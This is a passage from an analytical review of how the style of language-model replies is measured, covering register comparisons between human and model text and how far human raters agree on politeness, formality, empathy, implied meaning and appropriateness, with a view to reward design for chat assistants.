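Someone still has to choose the human texts. Nieth and colleagues could assign register by source, using BBC articles for news and wikiHow pages for instructions. They used only texts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, to exclude writing by language models. Excluding it from newer collections will be harder, especially if models are changing how people write. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports an analysis of more than 880,000 texts, which found that language models made writing styles more alike.

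The right reference texts for a chat assistant aren't obvious, because before 2022 hardly anyone wrote patient answers to whatever a stranger typed. A developer could use customer-service emails, question-and-answer forums or letters from librarians, and each would lead to a different preferred reply to the traveller with the misspelt ticket.

When a text's source doesn't settle its register, people have to judge it, and they agree only moderately. In *Developing a Bottom-up, User-Based Method of Web Register Classification*, Egbert, Biber and Davies (2014) paid 908 internet users to classify a random sample of 53,000 web pages, with four people rating each page. About 48,000 pages remained after the researchers removed dead links and pages of pictures. In an early pilot, raters had picked a register directly from a list, but agreement was so low that the researchers dropped this method.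 After ten pilots, they settled on a series of simpler questions about the situation, such as whether the text was originally spoken or written, whether it had one author or several participants, and whether it mainly told a story, described something or gave an opinion. The answers led to one of eight registers, and the rater then chose a narrower subregister from a short list.

| | Eight registers | Subregisters |
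|---|---|---|
| All four raters agreed | 36% | 24% |
| Three of the four agreed | 33% | 27% |
| No majority | 31% | 49% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Raters agreed much more on some registers than on others. Kappa was 0.86 for interactive discussions such as forums and 0.82 for song lyrics and poems, but only 0.36 for opinion. It was lowest, at 0.26, for "informational persuasion", a category the researchers added during the pilots for pages that use facts to persuade.

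Egbert and colleagues object that kappa assumes one best label for each page, when many pages mix registers. They have a point, since 60% of the two-against-two splits between raters were between narrative and either description or opinion, and a page can easily combine these, as when a travel story also recommends a hotel. Henriksson, Hellström and Laippala (2025), in *Analyzing register variation in web texts through automatic segmentation*, built a program to find where a page shifts from one register to another. By counting the common mixtures as categories, which they call exploratory, Egbert and colleagues can classify over 95% of the pages. But that figure includes pages on which two raters agreed and the other two each chose something else. Narrative, description and opinion are also the most common labels, so careless raters would often split among them too.

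The warm ticket reply also mixes information with reassurance. Its contractions can be counted exactly, but the choice of register to compare them with is a matter of opinion.

### What a match leaves out

Even if everyone accepts the reference texts, matching them only makes a reply typical. If most airline emails are stiff, a model that matches them will write stiff emails too, and these won't reassure a nervous first-time flyer. Nieth and colleagues warn that texts close to the human distribution may not be fluent or accurate, or tell a convincing story.

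The counts also don't capture most of tone. "As I have already asked, please send the form by Friday" adds a pronoun, a perfect verb and an adverb to the neutral version, but none of Biber's features measures the annoyance these words convey.

Nieth and colleagues cut their texts to about 400 words because the features become stable at around that length. The formal ticket reply has only 15 words, so its one passive verb gives it a rate of 67 passives per thousand words. Changing "are permitted" to "are possible" would drop the rate to zero. The distance also describes a whole set of texts, while a reward usually scores a single reply. Nieth and colleagues suggest that developers could train models to reduce the distance, but a developer would have to score replies in batches or work out how much each one contributes. The method is much better at describing how a model usually writes than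 at choosing between two short answers.

### The register of language models

A base model is a language model that has only learned to continue text. Some companies release both a base model and its instruction-tuned version, which has been further trained to follow instructions and has often had preference training too, so researchers can compare how the two write.

For *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) collected 12,000 human texts, including academic articles, news, fiction and podcast transcripts. They gave about the first 500 words of each text to six models, asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the results with how the human text continued. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 in two sizes.

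GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate, as in its sentence about a boxer who, "leaning on his agility, dances around the ring". It used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") at 2.1 times the human rate. The instruction-tuned Llama models also overused both, while the base versions stayed much closer to human rates. Larger models did not write more like humans than smaller ones. A program given only the feature counts identified which of the seven sources had written a text 66% of the time, against 14% by guessing, and misclassified only 4.2% of the models' texts as human.

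The instruction-tuned models seem to have a register of their own, and it turns up in genres where it doesn't belong. It isn't simply officialese. Official documents and academic prose are full of passives, but GPT-4o used passives without a named doer about half as often as people did. Participial clauses were associated with storytelling in Biber's study. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's texts, and Reinhart and colleagues point out that such a word is unremarkable in fiction but conspicuous in a newspaper.

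Milička and colleagues ran a similar test on 16 models in English and Czech. They divided each model's average shift on a dimension by a measure of how much the two parts of the human texts differed, so that ordinary variation within those texts wouldn't count against the model. In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 did best, with an overall shift about as large as the difference between the two human parts. OpenAI's old base model davinci-002 also did very well. Most models moved texts toward the informational end of Dimension 1 and the explicit end of Dimension 3, and away from the abstract style that passives help to mark, which fits the shortage of passives in GPT-4o.

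Some of this is due to the model's instructions rather than its training. When Milička and colleagues replaced their short instruction to GPT-3.5 with the long one that OpenAI used for ChatGPT in 2023, the register shifted a great deal.

The shifts were far larger in Czech than in English. Claude 3 Opus, the best model in Czech, scored close to 40, where 0 would mean no shift, and hardly any model scored worse than that in English. The Czech results can't show how much of the shift comes from instruction tuning, because no base model wrote usable Czech.

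Both of these studies favour base models to some extent, since base models have only learned to continue text. Nieth and colleagues add that the opening already contains the register's patterns, so a model can continue them without working out what the situation calls for. They instead gave their models a description, which for a conversation included the speakers' ages and jobs, how they knew each other, where they were and what they talked about. They tested seven instruction-tuned models on five registers: conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, short stories and news.

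In every register, each model's texts were further from the human texts than human samples were from each other. Adding up to three human examples to the prompt usually helped only a little. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) similarly found that prompting reduced some differences only slightly. The ranking of the models depended on the register, which an overall score for sounding human would have hidden. The Qwen models came closest to the human texts in conversation, stories and news, while Apertus, an openly documented 70-billion-parameter model, came closest in academic introductions and how-to articles.

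The gap was especially wide in conversation, where the text from all seven models was less involved than real speech. But the human texts were transcripts, while the models had to write a conversation. A person given the same task would probably write something more like a play than a transcript, so part of the gap may come from the task rather than from the use of AI.

Instruction tuning seems to pull different kinds of text toward one noun-heavy style. The evidence for this is fairly good, because Reinhart and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of the same models. It is less certain that tuning also makes texts within a register more alike. Nieth and colleagues found that model-written texts varied less than human texts in four of the five registers but more in conversation, and they tested no base models because those tend not to follow instructions. Gude and colleagues found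 that newer instruction-tuned models wrote news with less varied grammar than either journalists or older base models, but the difference between the models could be due to age, training data or tuning.

The same style also appears when models edit what people have written. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written with language models had half as many pronouns as essays people wrote themselves, and a third more adjectives. Even when the models made only minimal edits, pronouns fell by 31% to 56%. People's own revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

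All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may write differently. The studies also don't show which part of instruction tuning is responsible for the noun-heavy style. Reinhart and colleagues mention two possible causes, the preferences of the people who rated the replies and the kinds of task in the training data, such as summarising, but companies don't publish enough detail to decide between them. If the raters' preferences are responsible, the raters may have liked the style itself or the fuller answers that happened to come with it.

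## How far people agree on politeness and formality

Somebody has to read a reply to judge whether it sounds polite, whereas a program can count its passives. Researchers have collected tens of thousands of such judgments, mostly by paying people online to rate single sentences or short requests. People agree fairly well about texts that are plainly rude or courteous, sloppy or stiff, but much less about everything in between.

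### Politeness in 10,957 requests

Much of this work follows the pattern of *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013). The researchers collected 4,353 requests that Wikipedia editors made to one another and 6,604 from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. Every request was two sentences long and ended in a question. Five people in the United States rated each one by moving a slider between "very impolite" and "very polite". They were asked to imagine that a co-worker had emailed them the request, which gave them some context but didn't specify whether the co-worker was a friend or a boss.

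Some people hardly move a slider while others push it to the ends, so the researchers standardised each rater's scores by subtracting that rater's average and dividing by their standard deviation. A score of zero means average for that rater, which needn't be neutral. If most of the requests a rater saw were courteous, a merely civil one would get a negative score. A request's politeness score is the mean of its five standardised ratings.

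These means had a standard deviation of 0.7, which gives a rough idea of how closely two raters agree. If r is the correlation between two raters, the variance of a five-rater average is

1/5 + (4/5) × r

Unrelated ratings would give a variance of 0.2, and identical ones a variance of 1. The observed variance is 0.7², or 0.49, so the correlation between two raters (r) is about 0.36, and one rater's score predicts another's poorly.

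The researchers also sorted the requests into quarters by politeness score and counted how often all five raters came down on the same side, polite or impolite:

| Requests by politeness score | Wikipedia | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 62% | 37% |
| Second quarter | 8% | 4% |
| Third quarter | 3% | 6% |
| Top quarter | 51% | 46% |

Part of this contrast is automatic, because the same five ratings determine both a request's quarter and whether its raters were unanimous. A request that all five raters call polite is likely to have a high average and so land in the top quarter. When Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues assigned scores at random to measure this effect, unanimity stayed below 20% in every quarter. The agreement at the extremes is therefore real, though the 37% for the rudest Stack Exchange requests is weaker evidence of it than it seems.

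Sorting the requests into quarters doesn't change the overall rate of agreement. Averaged over the four quarters, all five raters agreed on 31% of the Wikipedia requests and 23% of the Stack Exchange requests. If each rater had tossed a coin, all five would have agreed about 6% of the time. So the raters shared some sense of politeness, but at least one dissented on more than two thirds of the requests.

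### A test on the easier half

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues trained a program to tell polite requests from impolite ones, using the words in each request and markers from politeness theory, such as thanks, apologies and hedges. On Wikipedia requests, the program was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 86.7% for people, which the researchers describe as close to human performance.

Both figures cover only the top and bottom quarters. The test left out the middle half, about 2,200 Wikipedia requests on which the five raters were hardly ever unanimous. Leaving them out is reasonable for finding which words make a request polite, but a reward has to score whatever the model writes. The researchers later used the program on about 400,000 requests, including those in the middle.

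The human figure is the share of requests for which the average of three new raters fell on the same side as the original score, so a single person would presumably have done worse. Even with averaging, the new raters put 13% of the clearest Wikipedia requests and 19% of the clearest Stack Exchange requests on the opposite side. The program came close to them only on the site it had learned from. After training on Wikipedia, it classified 67.5% of the Stack Exchange requests correctly, compared with 80.9% for people.

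Other researchers have also concentrated on clear cases. In *Hotter and Colder*, Friðriksdóttir, Nielsen and Einarsson (2025) had GPT-4o mini label some 800,000 comments from an Icelandic blog site, then asked volunteers to check a selection. For politeness, they took 1,100 of the 1,200 comments from the two ends of the model's five-point scale, partly because people agree more about extremes. They identified the extremes from the model's labels rather than the raters' own scores, so the agreement isn't circular. Krippendorff's alpha for politeness was 0.67, which means the raters still disagreed a fair amount, even about comments the model had rated as extreme.

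### Where "please" comes in the sentence

The Wikipedia ratings also show why a reward can't just count polite words. Requests with "please" in the middle, as in "Could you please say more", had an average politeness of 0.49, while those that began with "please" averaged −0.30. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues suggest that an opening "please" usually introduces a direct command, which can make the word seem insincere.

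The requests may also differ in substance. "Please do not remove warnings", one of their examples, is a reprimand wherever the "please" goes. Politeness also varied a lot around the averages. Of the requests that began with "please", 22% were still in the most polite quarter, close to the 25% expected by chance.

Other results fit Leech's absolute scale better. Requests with "could you" or "would you" averaged 0.47, while those with "can you" or "will you" averaged only 0.09. Requests that included thanks had the highest average, 0.87, and 78% of them were in the top quarter. Raters evidently respond similarly to some wordings, at least on average and when they all imagine a co-worker.

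### Formality, and why news looks worse than email

Formality might seem easier to judge, since contractions and slang are visible in the text. In *An Empirical Analysis of Formality in Online Communication*, Pavlick and Tetreault (2016) compared four kinds of text. Five raters scored each sentence from −3 (very informal) to 3 (very formal). The instructions described formal language only briefly and encouraged raters to follow their instincts, because the researchers wanted to know whether people's own ideas of formality agree.

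| Kind of text | Sentences | Standard deviation of average scores | ICC | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 1,701 | 1.4 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Answers to questions online | 4,977 | 1.3 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Blogs | 1,821 | 1.1 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| News | 2,775 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

The ICC here measures the reliability of the average of five raters' scores. For a single rater it would be about 0.49 for email and 0.11 for news. Weighted kappa compares one rater with the rounded average of the other four and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

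Pavlick and Tetreault call agreement reasonably strong except on news, but the table gives little reason to think that people are much worse at judging news. Agreement was lower where the sentences varied less, and a narrow range lowers an ICC even if the raters are just as good.

The table's figures are enough to estimate how much of the gap comes from this. The square of the standard deviation is the variance of the average scores, and multiplying it by the ICC gives the variance due to real differences between sentences.

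| | Email | News |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of average scores | 1.96 | 0.74 |
| From differences between sentences | 1.63 | 0.29 |
| From the raters | 0.33 | 0.45 |

True formality varies more than five times as much among the email sentences as among the news sentences, while rater noise is only about a third greater for news. If the news sentences had varied as much as the emails, the same raters would have reached an ICC of 1.63 / (1.63 + 0.45), or about 0.78. The extra noise may not be due to the news sentences themselves, because Pavlick and Tetreault took the news and blog ratings from an earlier project.

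A narrow range doesn't always matter this much. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* looks at how far supervisors agree about their staff. In ratings collected for research on scales with several questions, it attributes 13% of the reduction in reliability to narrow range. For scales with a single question, the figure was about 2%. It is therefore worth calculating the effect of narrow range before attributing low agreement to the choice of texts.

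*Inter-rater Agreement on Sentence Formality* (Lahiri and Lu, 2011) shows that the same raters can agree more when the texts are more varied. Two students scored 500 sentences from 1 to 5, with 125 each from blogs, news, online forums and academic papers. Alpha was 0.46 for blogs, 0.40 for news, 0.36 for forums and 0.08 for papers. For all 500 together it was 0.58, because the mix included easy distinctions, such as between a forum post and a sentence from a paper.

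The students agreed more on how to order the sentences than on what scores to give them. One gave many sentences a 4, while the other gave a similar number a 2, and Cohen's kappa for all the sentences was only 0.23. But among pairs of sentences that neither student scored as equal, they put 86% in the same order. That is encouraging for rewards, which usually come from comparisons. For sentences from academic papers, though, the figure falls to 61%, not much better than chance. Bad data may explain some of the disagreement, since many of the sentences that confused the students were fragments or two sentences run together.

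For *SQUINKY! A Corpus of Sentence-level Formality, Informativeness, and Implicature*, Lahiri (2015) had online workers rate 7,032 sentences in two rounds, with five ratings per sentence in each round and stricter requirements for workers in the second. The average scores from the two rounds had a correlation of 0.68 overall, 0.60 for blogs, 0.48 for forums and 0.35 for news. Pavlick and Tetreault's news and blog sentences came from this collection, and their ICCs of 0.39 for news and 0.58 for blogs are close to these correlations. The average of five people's ratings is thus moderately repeatable for blog sentences but only weakly repeatable for news sentences.

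The low figure is still a problem even though its cause is known, because a reward for news writing would have to rank sentences like these. The differences between them are small compared with the noise in the ratings.

### Mixed and neutral sentences

An average near the middle of the scale can come from raters who disagree widely or from raters who mostly choose the middle. Pavlick and Tetreault quote an email to a governor that complains about something done on purpose and adds that "whoever did it has at least one vote to go to hell". The five raters scored it −3, −2, 0, −1 and 3. They scored "You should try herbal peppermint tea" −1, 0, 0, 0 and 1.

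The averages of −0.6 and 0 are close, but the raters agree that the advice about tea is neutral and disagree about the email. The email addresses the governor by title and is rather carefully structured, but it also tells someone to go to hell. One rater apparently gave more weight to the title and another to the curse. A reward model trained on the averages would treat the email as slightly informal, which fits only one of its five ratings. Recording the spread of the ratings alongside the average would preserve this difference, though Pavlick and Tetreault used the average alone.

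The distinction also affects how to read the politeness study. If raters have to call every request either polite or impolite, they will split over neutral requests as well as mixed ones. Some of the Wikipedia requests in the middle quarters must be neutral, like the tea, and people who disagree about which side of zero those belong on disagree only slightly. The percentages don't show how many are mixed, like the email.

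Giving raters a neutral label avoids this problem. *ADAB* (Al-Khalifa, Ghezaiel and colleagues, 2026) sorted 10,000 Arabic comments, reviews and posts into polite, neutral and impolite, and 71% were neutral. The two raters reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 on a sample of 2,000 texts, so raters can agree on what counts as neutral. But these two were not typical readers. Both had doctorates in Arabic linguistics and belonged to the project team, and they spent nine months labelling about 100 texts a day and discussing the difficult ones by video call.

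### What clearer categories change

Instructions alone can make a large difference to how far people agree. Kumar (2021), in *Towards automatic identification of linguistic politeness in Hindi texts*, asked two people to label blog comments as neutral, appropriate, polite or impolite. The line between "appropriate" and "polite" follows Watts. For example, a respectful pronoun for an older person is only appropriate, because people would notice only if it were missing.

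The two people agreed on 50% of a first batch of 150 comments. Kumar concluded that they had not understood the categories and gave them a more detailed manual. They then revised their labels for the same comments, and agreement rose to about 80%.

Kumar's explanation is plausible because people don't distinguish between appropriate and polite in everyday life. But both raters had already seen the comments before the second round, so it wasn't a fresh test. The rise in agreement also doesn't show whether they came to interpret the comments the same way or just learned the same rule for labelling them.

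Rules can produce agreement on labels that other people would reject. *Casual as an Anchor* gives an example from GYAFC, whose "formal" sentences are informal ones that people rewrote to be more formal. A program trained on conventional labels accepted 91.1% of these sentences as formal. The researchers then wrote a stricter definition based on hedges, passives and nouns made from verbs. GPT-4o applied it to 1,000 of the sentences and accepted 9.8%. Three people who also examined the labels agreed well with one another (Fleiss' kappa above 0.7). The people who wrote the sentences presumably thought they were being formal, but they had made each sentence more formal than the original, while the new definition required it to be formal in absolute terms.

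Raters may shift their standards in a similar way. In Pavlick and Tetreault's study, "He bought and bought and never stopped" was among the news sentences rated least formal, with an average of −2.2, although it contains no slang or mistakes. It would seem more formal next to forum posts full of "LOL", but raters who were reading mostly news may have compared it with other news.

### Native and foreign readers

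For *TyDIP*, Srinivasan and Choi (2022) repeated the Wikipedia study in Hindi, Korean, Spanish, Tamil, French, Vietnamese, Russian, Afrikaans and Hungarian. They collected 500 requests in each language and had three native speakers rate each request. The same people also rated some requests in English, their second language. The average correlation between two raters was 0.46 in the native language and 0.36 in English.

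Srinivasan and Choi write that for all nine languages, raters agreed substantially more in their native language than in English, but their figures don't support this for every language. Korean speakers did agree much more in Korean, with a correlation of 0.60, against 0.34 for their English ratings. The two figures were nearly equal for Vietnamese and Afrikaans speakers, and Tamil speakers agreed slightly more in English (0.38 against 0.33).

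People are plausibly less sure of tone in a foreign language, but the selection of raters could also account for some of the gap. To qualify, people had to rate requests in their native language that a program had scored as very polite or very impolite, and the researchers dropped anyone whose scores were far from the program's. This favours people with conventional views about politeness in that language. The requests also differed between languages, so some sets may have been more varied.

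When Srinivasan and Choi kept only the most and least polite quarters of their data, a single rater fell on the same side as the average of the other two around 90% of the time. Agreement among the same raters looks much weaker when the middle half is included, with a correlation of 0.46. The best model averaged 81% on the clear cases, and in six of the nine languages it was at least ten points behind the human raters.

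*A Universal Vibe* (2026) found that people's formality scores for text written by a language model correlated with each other at 0.81 in English and 0.62 in Hebrew. That difference could be chance, because there were only 30 texts in each language. The researchers had also pushed the model toward or away from informality, which probably made the texts more varied than ordinary output.

### Style and content in the same texts

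Low agreement about style might just mean that online raters are careless. One way to check is to ask the same people to rate other qualities of the text. In *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer*, Lai, Mao and colleagues (2022) did this with 640 sentences that eight programs had rewritten to be more or less formal. Two proficient English speakers rated each sentence from 0 to 100 on how well it kept the original meaning, how fluent it was, and how well it fitted the intended style.

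The correlation between the two raters was 0.86 for meaning, 0.66 for fluency and 0.52 for style. Carelessness can't explain the lower agreement on style, because careless raters would have disagreed about meaning too. Lai and colleagues conclude that people's perceptions of style vary more than their perceptions of content.

The range of the texts may again be part of the explanation. Some programs preserved meaning much worse than others, so the raters probably agreed about some obvious failures. The results also depended on who was rating. Four pairs of raters each rated a quarter of the sentences, and the correlation between the two raters' style scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.68 across pairs. But every pair agreed less about style than about meaning.

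### Where an assistant's replies probably fall

Most competent replies from a chat assistant probably lie in the middle region, where people agree least. This is an inference, since none of these studies measured agreement about politeness or formality in an assistant's everyday replies.

People may agree less about the formality of an assistant's replies, partly because the clearest signals are missing. Pavlick and Tetreault had people rewrite 1,000 informal sentences to make them more formal and examined 100 of the results. Half of those rewrites changed the capitalisation and 39% changed the punctuation, while only 7% added politeness. An assistant's reply usually has its capitals and full stops in place already, and it rarely contains slang or insults. Even deliberate attempts at formality tend to score near the middle of the scale. *Casual as an Anchor* reports that people gave GYAFC's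 formal rewrites an average rating of 0.38 on a scale from −3 to 3.

For politeness, the replies might instead nearly all score close to the top of the scale. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) compared real users of an assistant with language models simulating users. The models were polite in every scenario, while the real users were mostly neutral. If assistants are as consistently polite as these simulated users, five raters may well agree that almost every reply is polite.

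That agreement would be of little use to a reward, which has to rank replies to the same prompt, because such replies can be close in quality. In *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns* (Ozcan and Allaf, 2026), three orthodontists scored three models' answers to worried patients from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including empathy and accuracy. The models' averages for the English answers were close, at 3.85, 3.86 and 4.04, though individual answers may have differed more.

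Replies from a single model are likely to be closer still. Asked about the misspelt name on the ticket, it might write "You can correct the name up to 24 hours before departure for $40" once and "You can change the name until 24 hours before departure, and the fee is $40" the next time. People who can easily tell the curt ticket reply from the formal one might rank these two by formality about as consistently as Lahiri and Lu's students ranked sentences from academic papers.

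## How far people agree on empathy, implied meaning and appropriateness

Politeness and formality often have visible markers, such as "could you" or a missing capital letter. Developers also want assistants that sound caring, notice when "I'm fine" means the opposite, and write what suits the occasion. Raters often have fewer visible markers to rely on when they judge these qualities, and how much they agree depends heavily on the question they are asked.

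### Empathy in 200 conversations

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared experts, crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) and language models. The study used 200 text conversations, 50 from each of four collections, in which one person describes a personal problem and another offers support. In three of the collections, 30 of the 50 conversations had earlier ratings in the middle of the range, so the study isn't limited to easy cases.

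Each collection has its own rating scheme, and the four schemes contain 21 questions in all. Some are about what the supporter does, such as giving advice. Others are about what a reply communicates or how it would make the other person feel. Three experts and three language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) answered every question for the relevant conversations. The experts, all co-authors of the study, were two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them.

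Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa that counts a four-point gap sixteen times as much as a one-point gap. Kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. For ten of the questions, the table shows the median kappa of the three expert pairs and the experts' agreement with the crowd and with Gemini.

| Question about the reply | Experts with each other | Experts and crowd | Experts and Gemini |
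|---|---|---|---|
| Gives practical advice or help | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Tries to explore the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Shifts the focus to the supporter | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Asks questions and encourages the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Would make the person feel validated | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Expresses warmth, compassion or concern | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
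| Dismisses the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Uses paraphrase to demonstrate understanding | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Validates the person's emotions | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Communicates an understanding of the person's feelings | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |

The experts agreed most about acts that are easy to point to, such as asking a question or giving advice. They agreed much less about whether a reply communicates understanding, which one of the schemes calls "interpretations". Kumar and colleagues attribute this to an unclear definition. The three pairs of experts had kappas of 0.26, 0.29 and 0.62 on that question, and the same expert was in both low-scoring pairs. The other two agreed fairly well, so the third apparently read the question differently.

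Gemini's agreement with the experts had a median of 0.60, slightly higher than the experts' agreement with each other, but the comparison favors Gemini. Kumar and colleagues compared Gemini with the median of the three experts' ratings, which evens out individual quirks, whereas they compared each expert with one other expert at a time. Gemini's prompt also contained a guide to empathic communication and three examples scored by experts, while the experts received only a brief overview.

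Gemini's agreement with the experts on whether a reply dismisses the person's emotions was only 0.17, and the other two models did no better. A reward that relied on any of them could easily miss dismissive replies. The three models agreed with one another (median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60), but models can agree because they make the same mistakes.

Crowdworkers agreed less with the experts, with a median kappa of 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20, but its detailed results support 0.33.) Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

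Some of their disagreements were about the basic meaning of a reply. The experts found one supporter's reply, "Yea, we all wish things were different", dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everybody goes through. One crowdworker agreed, but three others took it as validating the person's emotions, encouraging them to say more, or demonstrating understanding. In 48% of the conversations that the experts judged dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way.

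### What a speaker means but doesn't say

The supporters in these conversations mostly meant what they wrote. *CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026) instead studies remarks whose literal meaning is misleading. It uses 300 invented scenes, each with two to four sentences of context, the roles of the speaker and listener, and a remark such as "That's certainly one approach."

Fifteen undergraduates judged the speaker's main emotion, not the politeness of the remark, choosing from a list of eight: joy, trust, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation. The scenes covered five kinds of indirect speech, with 60 scenes of each kind. For each kind, only three of the students rated the scenes, and they rated all 60.

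All three raters chose the same emotion in 43 scenes, or 14%. Two of the three agreed in 163 scenes, and in the other 94 each rater chose a different emotion. On average, two raters agreed 32% of the time, against about 14% expected by chance, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.21. Kappa was 0.20 for "strategic politeness", meaning courtesy that hides criticism, 0.25 for sarcasm, and 0.06 for changing the subject to avoid an uncomfortable topic. Different students rated each kind of speech, so some of these differences may be due to the students rather than the kind of speech.

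In one scene, a programmer accidentally deletes most of the day's work, and a teammate sighs, "Well, that went... great." All three raters chose sadness. In another, someone whose sibling keeps skipping their turn to cook says, "Oh, it's fine, go ahead and go; I can make dinner again." Here the raters disagreed, choosing sadness, surprise and joy.

These raters disagreed most of the time, even though they knew who was speaking to whom and which of them had more power, which people who rate politeness often don't know. Some of the disagreement must come from the list of emotions, which doesn't include resentment or embarrassment. In a third scene, a colleague asks Jamie about data missing from some slides, and Jamie responds by offering everyone doughnuts. Two raters chose surprise and one chose anger, though many people would probably say that Jamie is embarrassed. The students also had no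 practice round with feedback, and part of their introduction referred to the listener's emotion rather than the speaker's.

Chun and colleagues argue that the disagreement reflects real ambiguity. In 38 of the 94 three-way splits, the raters still agreed on whether the feeling was pleasant, unpleasant or neutral, which Chun and colleagues say random disagreement would not produce. But in 34 of those 38, the raters agreed that the feeling was unpleasant, and most of the feelings in the scenes were unpleasant. If 70% of all ratings were unpleasant, three people rating independently would all choose an unpleasant feeling 34% of the time (0.7³), close to the observed 36% (34 of 94).

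The students' separate ratings of how pleasant the feeling was are better evidence. The ICC for a single rater was 0.40 overall and 0.39 for strategic politeness. For strategic politeness, the ICCs for the feeling's intensity and the speaker's sense of control were both slightly below zero. So raters agreed somewhat on whether a courteous remark hid an unpleasant feeling, but not on how strong that feeling was.

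### Who has authority over tone

Asking the speakers can't settle these disagreements, because Chun and colleagues' speakers are fictional. Even real writers are poor judges of how they come across. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005) found in five experiments that people tend to overestimate how well they convey emotion and tone by email. Two of the experiments suggest that this happens because people find it hard to set aside their own perspective. For example, a writer rereading an email hears the joke they intended, even though the reader has only the words to go on.

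Riordan and Trichtinger (2016) report in *Overconfidence at the Keyboard* that readers are overconfident too. In their three experiments, writers trusted friends more than strangers to interpret an email correctly, but friends were no more accurate. They conclude that relying on friendship and context to interpret emotion in emails doesn't work and sometimes makes things worse. If they are right, giving raters more background may help less than the earlier example of the file request suggests.

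*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared writers' own labels for the emotions in their texts with labels from other people and from language models, and found a significant mismatch. Outside labelers had trouble with mixed feelings, such as frustration underneath gratitude. A sentence like "I got a cup of coffee" can express different emotions depending on who writes it and when.

Tone is the attitude that people hear in a text. The writer is usually the best authority on what they felt or intended, but that doesn't settle how the text sounds to others. Suppose a manager means "As I have already asked, please send the form by Friday" as a neutral reminder, but the whole team hears annoyance. Even if the manager sincerely denies being annoyed, the email will still sound annoyed to the team. The case for relying on the reader is even stronger with the warm ticket reply, because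 its purpose is to reassure the traveller. If it makes her feel patronised, the writer's good intention doesn't help her.

The person addressed, bystanders and experts can disagree about the same reply. In one of Kumar and colleagues' collections, the people who had described their problems also rated how far the replies made them feel understood, validated, accepted and so on. Across six such questions, their median kappa was 0.33 with the crowd and 0.11 with the experts.

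Crowdworkers may have agreed with the support-seekers more than experts did because both groups scored generously, rather than because crowdworkers understand people in distress better. The support-seekers mostly gave scores of 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, and the crowd's scores were also high. Weighted kappa penalises a consistent gap between two raters, so an expert who ranked the replies exactly as the support-seekers did, but scored each one two points lower, would seem to agree with them less. Kumar and colleagues suspect that both groups inflated their ratings. Comparing how each group ranks the replies would help to separate the two explanations.

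Matthew Groh, who co-wrote the study, makes the case for experts in Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026). He regards empathic communication as a skill, and says that people who haven't learned its patterns can't truly recognise it in conversations. This is convincing for judging whether a supporter asked an open question or jumped to advice, but much less so for judging whether somebody felt understood, because that person has evidence no expert has.

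Experts may still be right that a reply was bad for the person who liked it. Groh gives the example of "You did everything right, this had nothing to do with you", which may be comforting but untrue. An expert can agree that this reply sounds kind and still object that this sort of kindness is inappropriate.

### Dialect and appropriateness

People find it harder to agree on whether a reply is appropriate. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) found this in *Data Caricatures*, which examined how well web texts used to train language models represent African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules that many African Americans speak. Their three raters were all native speakers who had studied linguistics or computational linguistics.

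The raters judged on four-point scales whether a text contained features of the dialect and whether a human seemed to have written it. If they answered yes to both, they also judged whether a native speaker seemed to have written it, whether it might reflect a harmful stereotype, and whether it would ever be appropriate for a language model to generate it in response to a user. Deas and colleagues then reduced the four-point ratings to two categories and averaged Cohen's kappa across pairs of raters.

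| Question about the text | Kappa, two points | Kappa, four points |
|---|---|---|
| Contains features of the dialect | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Seems to be by a native speaker | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Appropriate for a model to generate | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Might reflect a harmful stereotype | −0.02 | 0.01 |

The raters could tell whether a text was in the dialect but hardly agreed on whether a model should write it. They may have had different objections. Many of the texts contained swearing, which one rater might find unacceptable and another harmless. Some people may also dislike a chatbot using the dialect at all. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that used mainstream English.

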